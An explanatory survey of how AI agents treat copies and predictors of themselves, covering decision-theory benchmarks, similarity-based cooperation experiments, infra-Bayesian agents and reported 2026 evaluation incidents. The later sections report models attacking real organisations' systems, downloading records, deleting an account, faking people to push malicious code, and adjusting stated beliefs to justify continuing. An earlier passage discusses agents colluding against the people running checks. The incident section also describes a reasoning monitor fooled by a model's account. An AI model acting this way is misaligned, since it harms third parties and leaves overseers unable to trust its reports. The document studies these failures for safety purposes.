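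The sharp threshold depends partly on the answer assumed for the unsolved question about proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still appears at high transparency, but without a single cutoff. The restriction to eight programs matters more, because a real opponent could submit a program that isn't on the list.

A theorem in the same paper covers the case where each player can replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but takes whatever action the player likes. Then the only equilibrium outcomes in which players don't randomize are those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. If only one player can do this, that player still defects in every such equilibrium. Extra information about an opponent is useless if the opponent can change its behaviour without changing the information. Duclaux and colleagues give the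 example of testing a system on sample inputs, which deters misbehaviour only if the system can't distinguish the samples from real inputs.

Cooperation between AI agents is sometimes undesirable. Some safety methods have one AI system check or argue against another. Each system may be tempted to report the other, though both do better if both stay silent. If they cooperate in this way, they are colluding against the people running the check. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that designers should control what such agents can learn about each other. Their experiments support this only for small hand-written programs, and they acknowledge the gap between these and large neural networks.

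Agents that learn by trial and error may fail to learn to cooperate even with full access to each other. In a model from *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026), each player adjusts a single number. Raising it increases the player's chance of cooperating, and increases its opponent's chance by γ times as much. A player's own cooperation lowers its payoff by 1 and its opponent's cooperation raises that payoff by 2, so near the starting point selfish learners move towards cooperation only if γ is above one half. Todorov and colleagues then used neural networks and let training also set how strongly each player responded to the other. Networks that started above the threshold learned to cooperate, but those that started with no response to each other didn't reliably do so, although cooperation was available and would have given them higher payoffs.

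## Experiments and incidents with trained AI systems

The agents in the theorems follow a decision rule that someone specified. A language model instead learns how to choose from its training text and the answers that training rewards, so researchers have to run experiments to find out how it treats copies and predictors of itself. The easiest experiment is to ask the model directly.

### Questions about Newcomb-like problems

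In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions about situations in which an agent's decision gives evidence about what similar agents do. The set is now called DTBench and, according to Epoch AI, contains 537 questions. Of these, 407 test capability and have a correct answer. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and have no agreed answer.

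Guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was getting 98% right by August 2026. That is about eight mistakes in 407 questions, so the set can hardly measure any further improvement.

On the attitude questions, more capable models have tended to side with EDT. Oesterheld and colleagues first found this trend, and Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, note that Anthropic saw it again when evaluating Claude Opus 4.7. But a high EDT score mostly means that a model rejects CDT, because EDT and FDT usually give the same answer. Emery Cooper, who checked the questions, looked at those on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, excluding some that also measure other things. EDT and FDT agree on 13 of the remaining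 17. One of those 13 resembles a version of the smoking lesion in which both theories recommend smoking, and the model picked the equivalent of not smoking.

Training can change these attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment from August 2026 with Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6. The experimenters wrote 32 versions of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, such as one about two market stallholders deciding whether to cut their prices. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. For each version, the experimenters sampled 16 answers, graded each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average.

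If half of the 16 answers cooperate, a cooperator averages −0.07 and a defector 1.07, so training makes defection more likely, even though each answer would get 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. The grading compares each answer with the alternatives while holding the rest of the group fixed, which is how causal decision theory (CDT) compares actions.

After 70 rounds of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 of its answers switched from favouring EDT to favouring CDT, and 2 switched the other way. When the experimenters asked whether cooperating in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma is irrational, it said yes in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with none before the training. They chose a setup that would produce the effect with few resources, and they think companies are very unlikely to train on anything so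 close to the twin dilemma. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the models' leaning towards EDT as expert opinion in its favour, since a different grading scheme might have made them lean the other way.

### Telling a model how similar its opponent is

A model's opinion about Newcomb's problem may not match what it does when it has to choose. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They varied the stated similarity between the model and the other player from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and sampled each decision ten times.

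When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often because it treated the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't control. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

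Some models read the score as the probability that the other player would make the same move, and usually assumed that it would otherwise defect. With the payoffs from the earlier twin dilemma (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a defector whose partner cooperates and gets 0), a score of 60% then makes cooperating worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and defecting worth 1. A few models assumed that the other player would otherwise make the opposite move. Cooperating is then still worth 1.2, but defecting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. Cooperating becomes better above a score of 50% under the first assumption and above Lewis's 75% under the second.

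Kundu and colleagues turn the first kind of reasoning into a definition. Two players who follow the same strategy are in a "similarity equilibrium" if neither would gain by switching, given that the other would make the same switch with probability b and otherwise not switch. If b is 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. If b is 1, the players are exact copies, and the equilibrium strategy is whichever is best for both when they act alike. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium once b exceeds one half. For values of b between 0 and 1, some games have no similarity equilibrium.

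Another language model searched the players' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximizing one's own payoff was prominent at every score. The argument that similar reasoners will choose alike became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. Concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. If their written reasoning is a fair guide, these models seem to cooperate for roughly EDT's reason and not out of kindness.

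The models were much worse at judging whether to trust a score. In a further test, Kundu and colleagues told five of them where the score supposedly came from, with sources including moral dilemmas, personality tests and, as a control, random coin tosses and die rolls. Matching coin tosses give two players no information about whether they will both cooperate, yet Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated when such a score was high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally recognized the random scores as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

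The models also overestimated their similarity when they judged it themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, their answers differed so much that pairs told their actual rate of agreement nearly always defected, for an average payoff of 1.02. When each model instead estimated the similarity from the other's answers and explanations, they cooperated more and the average payoff rose to 1.62. An impostor could exploit this by imitating a model's style of explanation or by supplying a high similarity score. Kundu and colleagues warn that fabricated scores could manipulate deployed agents, though their tests used imaginary payoffs in short games, and later models may examine such scores more critically.

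### Agents that plan for the worst case

Language models have to infer from a prompt that another player's behaviour depends on theirs. A programmer can instead build that dependence into an agent's model of its environment, for example with *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author introduced in 2020. The theory is meant for agents whose hypotheses don't include the true world, a case that the convergence theorem of Meulemans and colleagues doesn't cover.

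An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every hypothesis a probability and maximizes its average payoff. An infra-Bayesian agent can also have Knightian uncertainty, which means that it has no basis for assigning probabilities to certain possibilities. It keeps these together as a set, works out what each policy would earn under every member, and chooses the policy whose worst result is best:

V(π) = min over a in Ψ(π) of a(f), where a(f) = λ × E[f] + b

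Here π is a policy, Ψ(π) is the set of possibilities that go with it, and f is the payoff. Each member a of the set consists of a weight λ, a fixed amount b and a probability distribution used to calculate the expected payoff E[f]. When an observation rules out some outcomes, a Bayesian agent drops them from its calculations, but an infra-Bayesian agent adds the value it expected from them to b. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan that looked best at the start, which is also a goal of UDT.

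The set Ψ(π) can vary with the policy, so the agent can treat a predictor that reads its policy as part of the environment. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they call the first working agent of this kind. They tested it on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the predictor's accuracy is α, one-boxing earns an average of 10α dollars and two-boxing earns 10(1 − α) + 1, or $9 and $2 at 90% accuracy. The two averages are equal at 55% accuracy, which is Lewis's threshold for these prizes. The agent one-boxed above that threshold and two-boxed below it.

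This test is modest because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so a worst-case rule led to the same choices here as picking the policy with the highest average payoff. The result confirms that the program handles a known predictor correctly, but it doesn't show that the agent could discover one.

The worst-case rule mattered in a second experiment, which offered the agent two levers. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent didn't know which was which. In a risky world, the better lever sometimes gave a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents started with either an accurate estimate or a badly wrong one. Regret is how far an agent's reward falls short of what the best policy would earn if the true world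 were known.

| | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| **99% of worlds risky: infra-Bayesian** | 4% | 9.6 |
| **99% risky: Bayesian who expects 99%** | 4% | 9.6 |
| **99% risky: Bayesian who expects 1%** | 65% | 609.6 |
| **1% of worlds risky: infra-Bayesian** | 0% | 39.6 |
| **1% risky: Bayesian who expects 1%** | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent beat only the Bayesian whose estimate was badly wrong. It matched the well-informed Bayesian in dangerous worlds but did far worse in safe ones, where it gave up most of the gains to avoid a trap that was rarely there. The program so far handles only single-step decisions with a few hypotheses. It also relies on its designers to include the right hypotheses, since an agent can't guard against a trap that none of them contains.

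### Tests that reached real systems

In all these experiments, the researchers told the agent what situation it was in or gave it a short list of possibilities. In 2026, several Claude models being tested had to work out for themselves whether the systems they were interacting with were real, and some got it wrong.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. In a longer assessment, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident. In each test, a model's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, which was false because of a configuration error, and they didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

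Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on Python's main public package registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all of them scanners run by security firms, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a firm's live database. Earlier, it had remarked that the registry's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real registry would be a real and unacceptable attack, but then decided that it was probably in a simulation. By Anthropic's account, it mistook genuine security certificates for fakes because it didn't recognize their issuer, and it treated the date, 2026, as proof that the setting was staged. When the scanners installed its package, it concluded that they were scripted actors in the exercise.

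After its assigned target shut down, an unreleased research model made a more serious effort to test whether the internet it could reach was real, using about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It found a certificate that exactly matched the genuine published one, but some replies arrived implausibly fast and a well-known public data store seemed to be missing. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It then broke into nearby systems that it took for other contestants' targets but that belonged to unrelated organizations. It stopped when it recognized a real company.

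Claude Opus 4.7 realized that it had found a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because its name was almost the same as the fictional target's and the exercise network could reach it. The model downloaded user records and deleted an account. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and repeatedly tried to abandon the task, but another configuration error prevented it. The model then attacked outside systems, which it nearly always described as part of the exercise and never as simulated.

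### Whether a mistaken belief explains the attacks

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. The company said at the time that only Opus 4.7 had continued after apparent evidence that its target was real (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic has since revised this view and says it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

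Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence from the incident separately, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. The corresponding figures for the research model were 66% and 31%. Both models could therefore recognize most of the evidence as real, but they misread it during a task that they could continue only if the setting was simulated.

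Anthropic then tested whether correcting the belief would change the behaviour. It edited what the model had just seen or thought at particular points in the records, and let the model continue from each point many times.

| Model | What Anthropic added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** | Evidence that the internet was real | Said the target might be real in 88% of continuations instead of 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (45%) |
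| **Mythos 5** | A flat statement that the host was live on the public internet | Never pursued the original plan, though 22% of continuations looked for a simulated way to publish |
| **Research model** | A thought stating that the target was real | Stopped in 100% of continuations instead of 5.5% |
| **Opus 4.7** | A record showing that the company was years old | Acted against the company in 67% of continuations instead of 69% |
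| **Opus 4.7** | A notice that access was not permitted | Acted against it in 23%, mostly just reading |

A mistaken belief about reality explains the research model's conduct fairly well, since a firm statement of the truth always stopped it. Such a belief can't explain the conduct of Opus 4.7, which already knew the company was real and whose behavior depended on whether it had permission. Mythos 5 is the hardest to interpret, because strong evidence changed what it said but not what it did, while an explicit statement changed both.

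Part of the explanation may be that the model tended to continue whatever it was already doing. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90% of continuations. When the reminder came three steps earlier, it stopped in only 40%.

Mythos 5's stated probabilities also shifted to suit the task. When Anthropic asked how likely it was that the target was real, it said 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%, although it had learned nothing new. The stakes matter too, as in the earlier simulation arguments. Even at 5%, an agent that maximized expected value would attack only if it considered the harm to a real target less than 19 times as important as progress in a simulated exercise.

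The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in late July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but the project's maintainer rejected the code. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In August, it could not yet say to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

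In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to do this, but in other runs the agent did it even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. A false belief about the setting doesn't fully explain the behavior either, at least for Mythos 5. In Anthropic's experiment, the model often went ahead while acknowledging that the target might be real, and it reliably gave up its original plan only when it had explicit evidence that the target was real. The belief seems to have made the attacks easier to justify, even when the model wasn't sure of it.

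The models made these errors in answering an ordinary factual question about where they were, which did not involve a counterlogical. An agent that followed FDT perfectly could get the same answer wrong. One episode in AISI's test involved cooperation between similar agents. An agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. However, they coordinated through ordinary messages, which a CDT agent could also do.

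Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents at different organizations had different causes, but that nobody was monitoring the tests in any of them. Monitoring can still fail if it relies on a model's account of itself. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, would have caught it.

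Newer models do better in reconstructions of these tests. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, this time correctly, that the environment was simulated. If a model recognizes that it is in a reconstruction, its behavior there can't establish how it would treat a real target.
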